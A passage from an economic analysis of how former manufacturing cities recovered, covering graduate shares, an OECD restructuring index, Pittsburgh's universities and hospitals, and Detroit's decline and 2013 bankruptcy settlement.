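In every country with data, former hubs had a smaller share of graduates than other cities. The gap was widest in the United States, at 1.7 percentage points. Multiplying that gap by 2.42, the distance estimate for hubs, gives about 4 points of job growth a decade.

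Gagliardi and colleagues calculate what share of hubs would have recovered if every city had had its country's average proportion of graduates. In the United States the share rises from 17 to 30 percent, which would put American hubs level with British ones. It rises from 30 to 40 percent in France and from 47 to 56 percent in West Germany, but hardly changes in Britain or Italy.

By this calculation, a shortage of graduates explains most of the gap between American hubs and those in the other countries. But the result depends heavily on the high estimate of 2.42. In the direct comparison, the effect for hubs is only 0.87, about a third as large, which would explain far less of America's poor record.

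A percentage point of graduates also means different things in different countries. At the manufacturing peak, the graduate share averaged 4.3 percent across the cities studied, ranging from 2.5 percent in the average Italian city to 12.5 percent in the average American one. One more point therefore meant 40 percent more graduates in the average Italian city and 8 percent more in the average American one. The definitions differ too, since the British figures include professional vocational qualifications and the Italian ones are a share of all residents instead of workers.

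All these shares are very small by present standards. The study compares cities where one worker in 50 had a degree with cities where one in ten did, shortly before employers began to want many more graduates. Almost none of the cities had as high a share of graduates as an IT-services hub has now, and in none of them was the threatened work done by graduates.

### Measuring the blow itself

Gagliardi and colleagues select cities by how many factory jobs they had, not how many they lost, so a hub can count as recovered without having been badly hurt. Anjo lies in the car-making district around Toyota City, where the industry stayed strong, so its growth may be weak evidence of how a city replaces a lost industry. The same is probably true of some of the German hubs.

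Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, start from the losses instead. In *Resilient, bouncing back or trapped?*, Ahrend, Baertsch and colleagues (2026) examine 449 urban labour markets in Finland, France, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States between 1975 and 2023. They look for episodes of what they call industrial restructuring pressure, then map how each place adjusted.

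A companion paper, *Measuring industrial restructuring pressure in regions*, describes the index used in this work. The index adds up job losses in a city's declining industries and gives extra weight to losses concentrated in a few of them. For example, one city with 200,000 jobs might lose 10,000 in shipbuilding, while another of the same size loses 1,000 in each of ten industries. Both lose 5 percent of their jobs, but the index is higher for the shipbuilding city.

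The extra weight makes sense because ten thousand shipbuilders with similar skills are looking for the same few openings, and the yard's suppliers have all lost the same customer. In the second city, people outside the affected industries may hardly notice the losses.

The index counts outflows in the city itself, whereas the shift-share formula estimates a city's losses from national changes in its industries. The index can therefore register the closure of one large plant in an industry that is doing well elsewhere, but it also picks up local problems that the shift-share formula is meant to exclude. A badly run city, for example, may lose more employers and then find it harder to attract new ones. The index could make it look as if the losses caused that difficulty, when bad management caused both.

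Another difference is that Gagliardi and her co-authors start measuring every city in a country from the same date, while the OECD researchers can start when a particular city is hit, whether in 1981 or 2003. The OECD researchers also aren't limited to one type of shock, so their approach would suit a city that lost its call centres as well as one that lost its steelworks.

The three terms in the OECD title also distinguish outcomes that Gagliardi and colleagues combine. A resilient place holds up under pressure, one that bounces back declines and then recovers, and a trapped one declines and doesn't recover. By 2010, a city that had lost a fifth of its jobs and regained them could have the same growth rate as one that had never lost any. Gagliardi and colleagues would classify both the same way, based only on whether that rate reached the national average, even though people in the first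 city could have spent ten years looking for work.

### Productive regions and the years after 2010

Productivity is another possible predictor of recovery. An OECD paper, *Forty years of productivity and labour market resilience in European regions*, reports that regions with higher output per worker before a recession lost a smaller share of their jobs and were more likely to return to their earlier level of employment, except in the Covid-19 recession. Regions that lost the largest share of their jobs tended to have lower employment rates for years afterwards.

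The researchers measured output per worker before the losses, so the closures that followed can't have inflated it. Productive regions often have many graduates, so the two findings may partly describe the same places, but a town with an oil refinery has very high output per worker and may have few graduates. Getting through a recession is easier than replacing an industry that has closed permanently, because the old employers often rehire after a recession. Regaining an earlier number of jobs is also a less demanding test of recovery than keeping up with the country.

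The end date also matters, because the data in the six-country study stop in 2010, soon after a severe recession. Barreto and colleagues found that areas exposed to import competition eventually gained more jobs than they lost, but the gains took time. Some cities that had not recovered by 2010 may have done so since. The OECD study of 449 labour markets covers these later years, running to 2023, but it shares only three countries with the earlier study. Neither study covers Poland, so neither provides direct evidence about Łódź.

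### From a predictor to a policy

In *From steel to skills*, Gagliardi and her co-authors recommend investing in local colleges as a form of industrial policy. They point out that governments trying to revive old industrial areas mostly subsidize physical capital, such as buildings and machinery. Their statistics make investing in colleges a reasonable idea to try, but the paper doesn't test it.

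They measured the advantage of already having graduates when the factories began to close. The universities behind that advantage were at least 20 years old at the time, and most were over 50. By contrast, a city that opens a college after losing its main industry has to wait years for the first graduates and then has to keep them. Graduates are the most likely to leave a weak job market, so a new college in a city with little work for them may train staff for employers elsewhere.

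The study also has no data on which cities received government help. Cities with many graduates may have been better at winning subsidies, in which case some of the apparent effect of graduates was due to the subsidies. Comparing countries doesn't solve this, because six countries are too few to separate the possible explanations. West Germany had the highest recovery rate and its own set of regional policies, but it also had strong exports and only 20 years of data.

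More immediately, governments could use the OECD index to identify cities where losses are accumulating in one industry, and to compare how similar places fared after similar losses. To learn whether a particular subsidy or college made the difference, researchers would still need to compare places that received it with similar places that did not.

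## Pittsburgh: universities and hospitals after steel

Pittsburgh had two research universities and several large hospitals before its mills closed. They helped the city recover, but the usual account that they rescued it is incomplete. The first stage of the recovery depended partly on large numbers of people leaving, and it was over before most of the software and robotics firms arrived.

### The collapse

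Manufacturing provided almost a third of the Pittsburgh area's jobs in 1970, 14 percent in 1990 and about 7 percent in 2010. The worst losses came in the early 1980s. WHYY's *How to close a steel mill* puts them at about 95,000 manufacturing jobs between 1980 and 1983, in a labour force of one million. Total employment fell by about 78,000, or 8.5 percent, in the two recessions of those years, while national employment fell by 2.2 percent, according to Venkatu.

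Unemployment in the region peaked at over 17 percent in 1983, when more than 200,000 people were out of work and over 4,000 were leaving every month, according to the trade magazine Smart Business. At that pace the region would have lost nearly half a million people in ten years. It lost less than half that many during the 1980s, so either departures slowed or births and new arrivals offset some of them.

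The decline had been visible for a long time. Researchers had predicted it accurately in the 1960s, according to RealClearPennsylvania's *Pittsburgh's Permanent (and Incomplete) Transformation* (2026), a review of University of Pittsburgh economist Christopher Briem's book *Beyond Steel* (2026). Steel companies had been investing elsewhere for decades, and nobody opened a minimill, a smaller and cheaper kind of steel plant, in the region in the 1970s or 1980s.

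Even so, many people expected the mills to reopen. When the Dorothy blast furnace shut down, local people heard that the company was only mothballing it. Towns along the Monongahela River, where many of the big mills stood, could hardly plan for a future without steel while they hoped to get it back. "We can't eat grass," a councilwoman replied when planners proposed in 1988 to hold a garden festival on part of the closed Homestead works.

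### From research grants to jobs

A federal research grant brings outside money into a city, much as an order for steel does. In 1955 the University of Pittsburgh (Pitt) held just under $2.5 million in federal research contracts. That amount grew fivefold under Edward Litchfield, the chancellor Pitt hired that year, and passed $1 billion early in this century.

Litchfield also tried to build a research park, decades before most cities considered one. Briem recounts that in 1962 he proposed putting a roof over much of a mile-long ravine between Pitt and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and filling it with laboratories, a computing centre and eventually a nuclear reactor. The initial cost was over $250 million. Business leaders showed little interest, Pitt ran into deficits, and Litchfield resigned in 1965.

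Carnegie Mellon specialised in engineering and computing. It founded its Robotics Institute in 1979 with a grant from Westinghouse, an electrical company based in Pittsburgh. Large sums of state money followed after the steel industry collapsed, through two programmes that Armstrong describes in detail in *Industrial Policy and Local Economic Transformation* (2021).

The first, the Ben Franklin Partnership, began funding a technology centre in Pittsburgh in 1983 and spent $76 million across Pennsylvania in its first four years. The second, Strategy 21, was a plan that the mayor, county commissioners and heads of both universities wrote in 1985. By 1988 the state had allocated more than $280 million to the plan's projects, including a research park on the Monongahela and a research centre in Gulf Oil's old laboratories. The plan also covered highways and the airport.

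Federal agencies paid for two other Strategy 21 projects. The Department of Defense funded a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon, and in January 1986 the National Science Foundation approved money for a supercomputing centre. Private foundations also became important funders. In 2021 the Richard King Mellon Foundation, built on a Pittsburgh banking fortune, pledged $150 million to Carnegie Mellon, partly for a robotics building on the site of a former steelworks.

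In 1995 Carnegie Mellon leased an old foundry in the Lawrenceville neighbourhood for a centre that develops robots for industry and government. Google opened an office on campus in 2006, and Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Uber arrived after 2010. The university also made it easier for academics to start companies. Its computer science dean said in 2016 that five to 15 faculty members took leave every year, and that most came back.

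These firms attract a lot of attention but don't employ many people. High-technology industries provided about 5.5 percent of the area's jobs between 2011 and 2015, close to the median for the 50 largest American metropolitan areas. According to a Brookings Institution report that Venkatu cites, Pittsburgh had at least twice the national average of research activity in fields such as robotics and artificial intelligence, but a smaller share of jobs in those industries than the country as a whole. Much of the commercial benefit of Pittsburgh's research probably goes elsewhere.

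Hospitals employ far more people. Health care and social assistance provided about 189,000 jobs in 2016, more than twice as many as manufacturing and five times as many as education. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), which grew out of the hospitals around Pitt's medical school, is Pennsylvania's largest private employer.

The historian Gabriel Winant argues in *The Next Shift* (2021) that the decline of steel was itself one of the reasons hospitals grew. When the mills closed, young people moved away, leaving an ageing population that needed a lot of treatment. The steelworkers' union had won generous health insurance for its members, and from 1966 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, paid for much of their care.

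The timing suggests that hospitals and emigration deserve more of the credit for the early recovery, because jobs and incomes recovered before the robotics centre opened in Lawrenceville. The recovery took about ten years. By July 1990 the area had about 2 percent more jobs than in July 1981, and its income per head returned to the national average by the early 1990s. Income per head includes pensions and benefits, however, so it can recover in an ageing region even if wages don't.

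### Why Pittsburgh did better than Cleveland

Cleveland, 130 miles away, also lost much of its industry and had strong universities and hospitals. Armstrong compares the two metropolitan areas.

| | Pittsburgh, 1980 | Pittsburgh, 2015 | Cleveland, 1980 | Cleveland, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head, in 2015 dollars | $28,552 | $50,756 | $30,631 | $47,783 |
| Jobs per 100 residents | 46 | 64 | 52 | 62 |
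| Population, millions | 2.65 | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.06 |
| College graduates | 14% | 33% | 15% | 29% |
| Share of jobs in manufacturing | 26% | 6% | 30% | 10% |

Employment, calculated as jobs per resident times population, grew by about 23 percent in Pittsburgh and 13 percent in Cleveland. Pittsburgh's growth was still well below the country's. The rise in jobs per resident exaggerates Pittsburgh's success, because population loss alone would have produced about a third of that rise.

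The graduate share doesn't explain the difference. Gagliardi and colleagues use Pittsburgh to illustrate their finding that cities with more graduates recovered better, but Pittsburgh had slightly fewer graduates than Cleveland in 1980. Its lead in graduates came later, and may have been both a cause and a result of the recovery.

Armstrong's explanation is political. Ohio spent $100 million on its technology programme in the first four years, compared with Pennsylvania's $76 million, but a business group ran much of the Cleveland part. A centre for advanced manufacturing there gradually turned into a consultancy for existing factories. A biotechnology partnership faltered when its members disagreed, and the two main medical institutions announced separate research buildings.

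Pennsylvania gave the leading role to universities and would fund only one centre per region, so Carnegie Mellon and Pitt had to apply together, although their leaders did not get on. Carnegie Mellon's president, Richard Cyert, wrote to the governor in 1981 that his university would "exist and prosper without help from the State," but by 1985 he was offering to help turn Pittsburgh into a national centre for advanced technology.

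*Development Starts With Historical Endowments* (2021), a reply in the same journal, argues that the two regions also began with different technological resources. EntreWorks' summary of the debate, *Do Economic Development Policies Matter?*, adds that Cleveland's universities may have had less capacity than Pittsburgh's. Armstrong accepts that Carnegie Mellon was already strong, since a survey of deans ranked its engineering school in the national top ten in 1976. But he notes that Yale and the University of Illinois ranked above it in 1983 without transforming the places around them.

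Comparing two cities isn't enough to establish the effect of the 1980s programmes. Shale gas may also have raised incomes in Pittsburgh before 2015, which makes that effect harder to isolate. Armstrong makes a good case that Pennsylvania's policy changed how the universities behaved, but how many jobs resulted is less clear.

### Teachers' colleges and asylums

In *Do Universities Improve Local Economic Resilience?*, Howard, Weinstein and Yang (2022) compared American counties that had received teachers' colleges with those that had received asylums to test whether universities protect local economies.

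States built both kinds of institution between 1830 and 1930. Both needed land, attractive surroundings and good transport, and politicians often bargained over the sites. Towns were glad to get either kind, and residents of Kankakee, Illinois, celebrated with a bonfire and a band when their town won an asylum in 1877.

The colleges and asylums were about the same size relative to their counties in the early twentieth century. Most of the colleges then grew into regional universities, and their enrolment rose from about 2 percent of the county's population in 1934 to well over 10 percent by 1970, while the asylums stayed small. The economists compare 204 counties that received a college with 126 that received only an asylum. The two groups had similar populations in 1840 and grew at similar rates between 1950 and 1980.

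The calculation has roughly this form:

job growth = a × college + m × factory share + c × college × factory share + state average + earlier population

"College" is 1 for a county that received a teachers' college and 0 for one that received an asylum. If factories left a county vulnerable, m should be negative, and c should be positive if a university protected it from some of the damage.

In the Rust Belt states between 1978 and 2018, m was about −2.4 and c about 2.0. If one asylum county had 20 percent of its jobs in factories in 1978 and another had 30 percent, employment in the second would typically grow by 24 percentage points less over the next 40 years. The gap between two college counties with those factory shares would be about 4 points. For the whole country between 2000 and 2018, the corresponding gaps were 12 points for asylum counties and 2 for college counties.

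Factory employment fell about as much in the college counties, so the protection came from growth in other industries. The evidence for this protection is good but imprecise. The Rust Belt sample has only 103 counties, and the 20-point benefit has a likely range of about 5 to 34 points. When the economists simply split counties into more and less industrial halves, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

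Much of the protection seems to come from the university's own spending. Students keep enrolling when jobs are scarce, and state funding is fairly steady, so the university keeps paying wages while factories cut them. Howard and colleagues attribute about 15 percent of the protection directly to this spending. They think the share is probably close to half when they include construction, students' purchases and the local jobs that depend on all this money.

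Graduates may account for some of the rest, but most of them leave. Each year the college counties awarded extra bachelor's degrees equal to more than 1 percent of their population, yet by 1980 the share of adults with a degree was only about 2 percentage points higher there than in asylum counties. The gap would have been far larger if the graduates had stayed. The economists also cite earlier research by Feyrer, Sacerdote and Stern, who did not find that Rust Belt counties with more graduates were more resilient.

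This is a reason to doubt the highest estimates from the six-country study, which attribute the whole benefit of living near an old university to its graduates. It also matters for Pittsburgh, because a university can support a city's economy by being a large and steady employer, even if its graduates move to California.

The comparison applies only loosely to Carnegie Mellon and Pitt, because none of the former teachers' colleges was a top-tier research university. When the economists looked at public research universities instead, the protection after 2000 was about 40 percent greater, but the difference could be due to chance. All the shocks they studied hit factories, mines or the wider economy, and none directly damaged universities.

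### Who the recovery left out

The most obvious objection to calling Pittsburgh a success is that its population never recovered. The area had roughly 2.75 million people in 1970 and 2.35 million in 2016. In 1995 it became the first large American metropolitan area where deaths outnumbered births.

Briem replies, in an interview for Kent State University Press' *Chris Briem (Beyond Steel) challenges Pittsburgh’s steel story* (2026), that weak growth often reflects departures from 40 or 50 years ago. The young adults who left in the 1980s had their children elsewhere, so a region can attract newcomers and still shrink. Some evidence suggests that Pittsburgh has attracted newcomers. By 2010 it ranked in the top fifth of the 100 largest metropolitan areas for the share of people aged 25 to 35 with a degree. Briem's explanation is a fair defence of the region's recent economy, but it doesn't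 reduce the losses of the 1980s.

The mill towns are a more serious exception to Pittsburgh's recovery. In 1996 McKeesport attracted a customer-service centre with up to 800 jobs, but it closed after 11 years, whereas the steelworks in nearby Duquesne had operated for 99. Braddock was losing people faster than anywhere else in the region when it became briefly famous as the setting for a Levi's advertising campaign. The universities and their spin-off firms were concentrated in the city's East End, and a laid-off steelworker in Braddock was unlikely to have the qualifications to work there. Many displaced workers in Pennsylvania lost earnings for years.

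Winant's book also makes the best-known criticism of the hospitals as employers, arguing that they replaced well-paid union jobs, held mostly by men, with poorly paid care work that falls largely to women, many of them Black. Average weekly pay in 2016 supports him, at $945 in health care and social assistance, compared with $1,164 in manufacturing and about $1,010 across all the industries in Venkatu's figures. Because doctors' salaries raise the health care average, many aides and cleaners earned far less.

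But most people looking for work after 1985 did not have the option of a steel job. Their alternatives included retail, which paid $532 a week, and hotels and restaurants, which paid $330. Those figures are low partly because many of the jobs are part-time. Steelwork also paid badly until unions organized the mills in the 1930s, so low pay in hospitals may not be permanent.

Nonprofit universities and hospitals are also exempt from property tax on most of their buildings. When a mill closes, the city loses the tax it paid, and a hospital that replaces it brings back jobs but not the tax revenue. Pittsburgh challenged UPMC's tax exemption in 2013 and dropped the case the following year. Defenders of the exemption point to free care and the taxes that employees pay. But staff who commute from the suburbs pay most of their local income tax where they live, and the city still has to maintain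 the streets around the hospital.

### Pittsburgh in 2026

Pittsburgh-area employment grew slowly but steadily from the spring of 2020 until this year, when growth stalled, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh labor market moving in the wrong direction in 2026* (2026). WPXI's *Pittsburgh area sheds 1,600 jobs in September* (2026) reports the latest decline, which is only about 0.1 percent of the area's jobs. One month proves little, but the loss is consistent with the rest of the year.

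In *Pittsburgh is on life support*, McGinley (2026) calls a new report on the region's population deeply pessimistic.

Investment in AI and robotics is nevertheless growing. Carnegie Mellon University's *How CMU Powers Pittsburgh’s Innovation Economy* counts more than 20 AI companies in the East End and describes a new 150,000-square-foot robotics centre at Hazelwood Green, a former steel site. The university has an interest in presenting this growth favourably, and the number of companies is weak evidence of how many people they employ. Uber's self-driving car project, which once drew national attention to the city, didn't stay long. Crow (2026), in *Pittsburgh’s tech boom isn’t reaching every neighborhood*, reports discontent in a survey of 200 residents.

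A more serious worry is that Pittsburgh depends on federal research money much as it once depended on steel orders. Cuts to science funding have already put pressure on the city's research. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would cap what it pays towards universities' overheads at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. Courts blocked the cap, but it showed how quickly the federal government could try to change its funding terms.

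The supercomputing centre faced a similar threat in the 1990s, when the National Science Foundation told the two universities that it would stop funding the centre and suggested a merger with one in Illinois, Pitt's University Times reported. The universities refused, and the centre survived. Broad cuts to federal research would be harder to withstand, because Pitt, Carnegie Mellon and UPMC would all lose money at once.

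## Detroit: one industry, a shrinking tax base and bankruptcy

Detroit had 1.85 million residents in 1950 and has about 649,000 now. Its metropolitan area has about 4.4 million, roughly as many as in 1970. Much of the explanation for the city's population loss therefore lies in what separated the city from its suburbs.

The wider metropolitan area has not done well either. Employment there grew by about 1 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's *2026 State of the Region* (2026). The report ranks the area last among 20 comparable regions for income per head, adjusted for living costs.

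### Factories left before the industry shrank

Detroit began losing factories while American carmakers still had almost the whole home market, whereas Pittsburgh's mills closed when the steel industry collapsed. Detroit had about 338,000 manufacturing jobs in 1947, according to the historian Thomas Sugrue's *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996). It lost about 150,000 of them between 1947 and 1963, according to *Declaration of Kevyn D. Orr* (2013), by the emergency manager Michigan had appointed with nearly all the powers of the mayor and council. Smaller carmakers such as Packard failed, and the three big ones automated their plants or moved work to the suburbs and other states. Foreign competition came later, and the American companies' share of the home market fell from 95 percent in 1955 to 75 percent in 1980 and 47 percent in 2008.

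The six-country study of former manufacturing hubs starts in 1970 for the United States, so it misses this first wave of losses.

| | City population | Jobs in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,850,000 | |
| 1970 | 1,511,000 | 735,000 |
| 1980 | 1,203,000 | 562,000 |
| 1990 | 1,028,000 | 412,000 |
| 2012 | 685,000 | 347,000 |
| 2025 | 649,000 | 235,000 |

The last jobs figure covers only wage and salary jobs, and the earlier ones seem to include other work, so the fall since 2012 is smaller than it looks. The figure comes from the City of Detroit University Economic Analysis Partnership's *The Detroit Economic Outlook for 2025–2030* (2026), which also estimates that the city had about 22,400 manufacturing jobs in 2025. Michigan State University's forecast implies about 247,000 manufacturing jobs in the metropolitan area, up from fewer than 200,000 in 2009. Only about one in eleven of the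 area's manufacturing jobs is now in the city.

Between 1970 and 1990, Detroit lost 44 percent of its jobs but only 32 percent of its people, as one would expect if cheap houses keep people in a city after jobs disappear. But between 1990 and 2012, it lost 33 percent of its people and only 16 percent of its jobs. Bad schools, crime and failing services are likely causes of the later departures, though old houses were also wearing out and many families lost their homes to foreclosure after 2007.

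### Race and the city limits

Segregation strongly influenced who could leave. In 1941 a developer built a half-mile concrete wall between a Black neighbourhood near Eight Mile Road and a planned white one, so that federal officials would insure mortgages on the white side. White workers could follow the factories to the suburbs, where sellers and lenders turned away most Black families. The city's population was 16 percent Black in 1950 and more than 80 percent in 2010.

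Many white residents would probably have left even if the factories had stayed. In *Was Postwar Suburbanization "White Flight"?* (2010), the economist Leah Boustan estimated that each Black arrival in northern and western cities between 1940 and 1970 led to 2.7 white departures. A booming city attracts migrants and also makes its residents rich enough to buy suburban houses, so she used farming conditions in the South to predict how many migrants each city would receive.

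In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court overturned a federal court's plan to desegregate schools across Detroit and 53 suburban districts. White parents could then avoid integrated schools by moving to the suburbs, which gave them another reason to leave the city.

Detroit has not annexed any significant territory since 1926, so it lost tax revenue when residents moved to the suburbs. In 2013 a resident earning $60,000 paid the city $1,440 in income tax. If the same worker moved to Livonia, a suburb to the west, and kept a job in Detroit, the city would collect $720, and Livonia would collect the property tax on the new house. Average income per head between 2007 and 2011 was $15,261 in Detroit and $31,959 in Livonia. *Poverty Rate by Race*, from the regional planning agency SEMCOG, shows that one in four Black residents of Southeast Michigan was poor in 2024, compared with one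 in ten white residents.

Chicago, Cleveland and Milwaukee were also severely segregated and surrounded by independent suburbs, yet none of them went bankrupt. Race and city boundaries help explain why Detroit did so much worse than its suburbs, but they don't explain as well why it did worse than those three cities.

### Less money from the state

The real value of Detroit's property tax base fell by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and 1990. The city responded by raising every tax to the legal maximum, and its residents had the highest tax burden per head in Michigan. The city then depended more on the state, which shares part of its sales tax revenue with local governments.

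Orr reports that those payments fell by $161 million, or 48 percent, between 2002 and 2012, which implies a drop from about $335 million a year to $174 million. The city's income tax receipts fell by about $95 million over the same period.

The state was only partly to blame, because the payments depend on population. The City of Detroit (2013) told its creditors that its population fell 25 percent, from 951,000 in 2000 to 714,000 in 2010. If payments had followed population, they would have dropped by about $84 million, roughly half of the actual loss. Most of the rest came from cuts Michigan made while its own budget was under strain, partly because the car industry was in trouble across the state.

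### Do big companies leave a city without entrepreneurs?

Detroit had plenty of entrepreneurs when the car industry began. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler consolidated the industry in the 1920s, according to the essay *Detroit's "Grand Bargain"*. One explanation for the city's later failure is that these companies left it with too few people who knew how to start a business.

The economist Benjamin Chinitz made this argument about Pittsburgh in 1961. He contrasted its steel companies with New York's garment trade, where almost anyone could set up a small firm. The children of a steel company's salaried managers were less likely to learn how to run a business. Local banks had less practice lending to small firms, and small-business owners had lower social standing. Large companies also made their own supplies or bought them from far away, so new firms had trouble finding local suppliers.

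A simple comparison of cities can't show whether Chinitz was right, because fast-growing places attract new businesses. Glaeser, Kerr and Kerr (2013), in *Entrepreneurship and Urban Growth*, therefore used mines to identify cities that were likely to have had big companies long ago. Mining and metalworking need expensive equipment, so cities near mineral deposits tended to develop large employers. The economists counted the mines known in 1900 within 500 miles of each of 291 American metropolitan areas, then repeated the exercise with a 250-mile limit.

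The calculation works like the one that used distance to old universities. Areas with more mines nearby in 1900 had larger workplaces in 1982, even in shops, finance and services, which don't use ore or coal. The economists then estimated how employment growth from 1982 to 2002 varied with the part of workplace size that the mines predicted. Where workplaces were one standard deviation larger, growth was 0.61 to 0.88 standard deviations slower, compared with 0.57 in a simple comparison that doesn't use the mines.

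The economists found the same relationship in warm parts of the country, where most cities were growing, and it held when they allowed for unionization and for the growth expected from each city's mix of industries. These results help answer the objection that mining areas declined for other reasons. But mines may also have affected schooling or pollution, and the economists call their conclusions tentative. Workplace size is a crude measure of entrepreneurship, and the study doesn't show which of Chinitz's mechanisms mattered.

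The argument also fits Detroit only loosely. Michigan was an iron-mining state, but the mines were in its far north, and Detroit's factories became huge mainly because of the assembly line. Pittsburgh is a bigger problem for the argument, because it was Chinitz's own example of a city without entrepreneurs and it recovered better than Detroit did. Dominant companies probably made Detroit's recovery harder, but Pittsburgh partly overcame the same obstacle with strong research universities and state money.

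### What the city owed

Detroit filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2013, with more than 100,000 creditors and debts it estimated at $18 billion. The table combines the city's estimates with the settlement that took effect in December 2014.

| Debt | Billion dollars | What creditors received |
|---|---|---|
| Water, sewer and other debts backed by their own revenue | 5.9 | Paid in full |
| Retirees' health and life insurance | 5.7 | About 10 cents on the dollar |
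| Pension shortfall | 3.5 (disputed) | Most of the promised pensions |
| Borrowing to fill the pension funds | 1.4 | About 13 cents on the dollar, plus some city property and leases |
| General city bonds | 1.1 | Full payment on the 0.5 that was secured; on unsecured bonds, 74 cents if a dedicated tax backed them and about 34 cents if not |
| Interest-rate contracts | 0.3 | $85 million |
| Other | 0.4 | Varied |

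The pension shortfall was the most contested figure. In *Opinion Regarding Eligibility*, the ruling that allowed the bankruptcy case to proceed, Judge Rhodes (2013) records that the pension funds' own actuary put the shortfall at just under $1 billion. The city's estimate was higher, mainly because it assumed lower investment returns. To pay $1,000 in 20 years, a fund needs $215 today if it earns 8 percent a year, but $258 if it earns 7 percent. The funds assumed about 8 percent, which the city considered unrealistic. Critics replied that the city's method was much harsher than normal practice. Rhodes did not resolve the dispute because the city was insolvent on either figure.

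An unlucky bet on interest rates made the city's finances worse. In 2005 and 2006 the city raised $1.4 billion for its pension funds, partly at variable interest rates. To protect itself against rising rates, it signed contracts under which two banks would pay if rates rose and the city's side would pay if they fell. Rates fell sharply in 2008, and by 2013 the city expected the contracts to cost about $45 million a year for the next ten years.

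Pensions and other old obligations took 38.6 percent of the city's revenue in 2012, and the city forecast that they would take 64.5 percent by 2017. Meanwhile, about 40 percent of its 88,000 street lights were out. Detroit had already cut its workforce by 22 percent since 2010 and imposed pay and benefit cuts in 2012. OnLabor's *What Detroit's Bankruptcy Plan Means for City Employees* reports that around 80 percent of the city's unionized employees had no collective contract.

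### The Grand Bargain

The most valuable asset the city could sell was the collection of the Detroit Institute of Arts. Christie's estimated that the works the city had bought were worth between $454 million and $867 million, and several creditors wanted the city to sell them.

Under the "Grand Bargain", charitable foundations pledged $366 million, the museum promised to raise $100 million, and the state paid $195 million upfront, all for the pension funds. Supporters valued the package at $816 million over 20 years, counting the state's early payment as $350 million. In return, the city transferred the art to an independent charity, and the retirees had to vote for the settlement.

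Detroit's retirees voted in 2014 to accept cuts to their benefits. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their full pensions but lost more than half of their annual increases. Other retirees took a 4.5 percent pension cut and lost their annual increases entirely, and some also had to repay interest that the city said it had credited to their savings accounts in error. If retirees had voted no, the 4.5 percent cut would have been 27 percent.

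Losing the annual increases cost many of these retirees more than the cut did. The cut lowered the average pension outside the police and fire services from about $18,000 a year to about $17,200, where it remains. Under the old terms, which added 2.25 percent of the original pension each year, it would have reached about $22,500 by 2025. Retirees under 65 also had to find new health insurance with only a small allowance from the city.

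Pensioners were getting far more than other unsecured creditors, and bond insurers protested. But the outside donors had offered their money only for pensions and the museum. Police and fire retirees also had a stronger claim to sympathy than most lenders, since they generally had no Social Security pension.

The settlement removed about $7 billion of debt and set aside $1.7 billion over ten years for services, equipment and demolition. The city had installed about 65,000 new street lights by the end of 2016. It paid little into its pension funds until 2024 because the Grand Bargain money and other sources covered most of the contributions. Moody's rated the city's debt investment grade that year for the first time since 2009.

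### Growth since the bankruptcy

The City of Detroit's *Detroit gains thousands of new residents for 3rd straight year* (2026) reports population gains of 3,233, 6,583 and 5,060 in the latest three annual estimates, after more than 60 years of decline. At the most recent pace, the city would need about 13 years to return to its 2010 population.

Some of the apparent turnaround comes from better counting. The Census Bureau used to leave out homes in renovated abandoned buildings and began including them after the city challenged its method, so earlier estimates may have exaggerated the decline. WXYZ's *Detroit's population sees growth for third consecutive year per U.S. Census data* reports that city officials believe the bureau still misses about 25,000 residents.

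Much of the growth has come from repairing empty buildings, and the mayor expects the city to run out of them. New housing is expensive to build. One project that combines a converted school with two new apartment buildings costs $35 million for 100 homes, or $350,000 each, while Data USA's *Detroit, MI* gives a median property value of $83,900 in 2024. Few builders will put up houses without a subsidy when they cost so much more to build than existing homes are worth.

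Downtown looks far better than it did in 2013. The mortgage company now called Rocket moved its headquarters there in 2010, and its founder, Dan Gilbert, has bought and renovated dozens of buildings. Ford bought Michigan Central, a huge railway station that had stood empty since 1988, and reopened it in 2024 as part of a technology campus that cost about $950 million.

The effect on employment is harder to find. Detroit had about 14,100 professional, scientific and technical jobs in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2023, though the 2025 figure is mostly an estimate and may include some Ford staff who work elsewhere. Jobs in finance and property fell by 17 percent between 2022 and 2023, probably because higher interest rates hurt the mortgage business. The city's reliance on one large lender exposes it to some of the same risk as relying on three carmakers.

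Many of the best jobs also go to commuters. In 2024, jobs in Detroit paid $83,700 on average, while employed residents earned $42,900. Axios' *Poverty, a critical issue in Detroit's mayoral race, is on the rise* (2025) puts the poverty rate at 34.5 percent in 2024, the highest since 2017. The rate averaged about 36 percent between 2007 and 2011, so more than a decade of recovery has barely changed it. Median income has risen 52 percent since 2010, but most of that was inflation. After inflation, household income per head was 4.6 percent lower in 2025 than in 2019.

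Neighbourhoods are safer, with 203 homicides in 2024 compared with 386 in 2012. But the outlook for jobs has weakened this year. In February, University of Michigan economists expected employment among residents to grow by 0.6 percent a year from 2027. By September they had lowered that forecast to 0.1 percent.

### Would earlier help have worked?

Detroit had received help long before 2013, but much of it went to employers. In 1981 the city cleared a neighbourhood called Poletown, moving about 4,200 people, so that General Motors could build a plant with a promised 6,000 jobs. The plant, now called Factory Zero, makes electric vehicles. In January 2026 the company cut it to a single shift and laid off about 1,200 workers. The federal government's rescue of General Motors and Chrysler in 2009 saved a great many jobs in the region, but the city still went bankrupt four years later.

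Earlier support for the city's own budget might have done more. In the 2012 financial year, Detroit spent $115.5 million more cash than it took in, not counting short-term borrowing. State payments at their 2002 level would have covered that gap with about $45 million left over, but not the $260 million gap the city forecast for 2015. More state money alone would therefore probably have delayed the bankruptcy rather than prevented it.

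A settlement with creditors would have had better prospects in 2004 than in 2013. The city had not yet made its bet on interest rates, and it had roughly 200,000 more residents to share the cost of its pensions and water pipes. It would also have had more houses worth saving than in 2013, when about 78,000 buildings were abandoned.

Detroit's bankruptcy took only 17 months, but official population estimates kept falling until 2022, even with the debts gone and the street lights working.

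## Manchester: city-centre services and regional government

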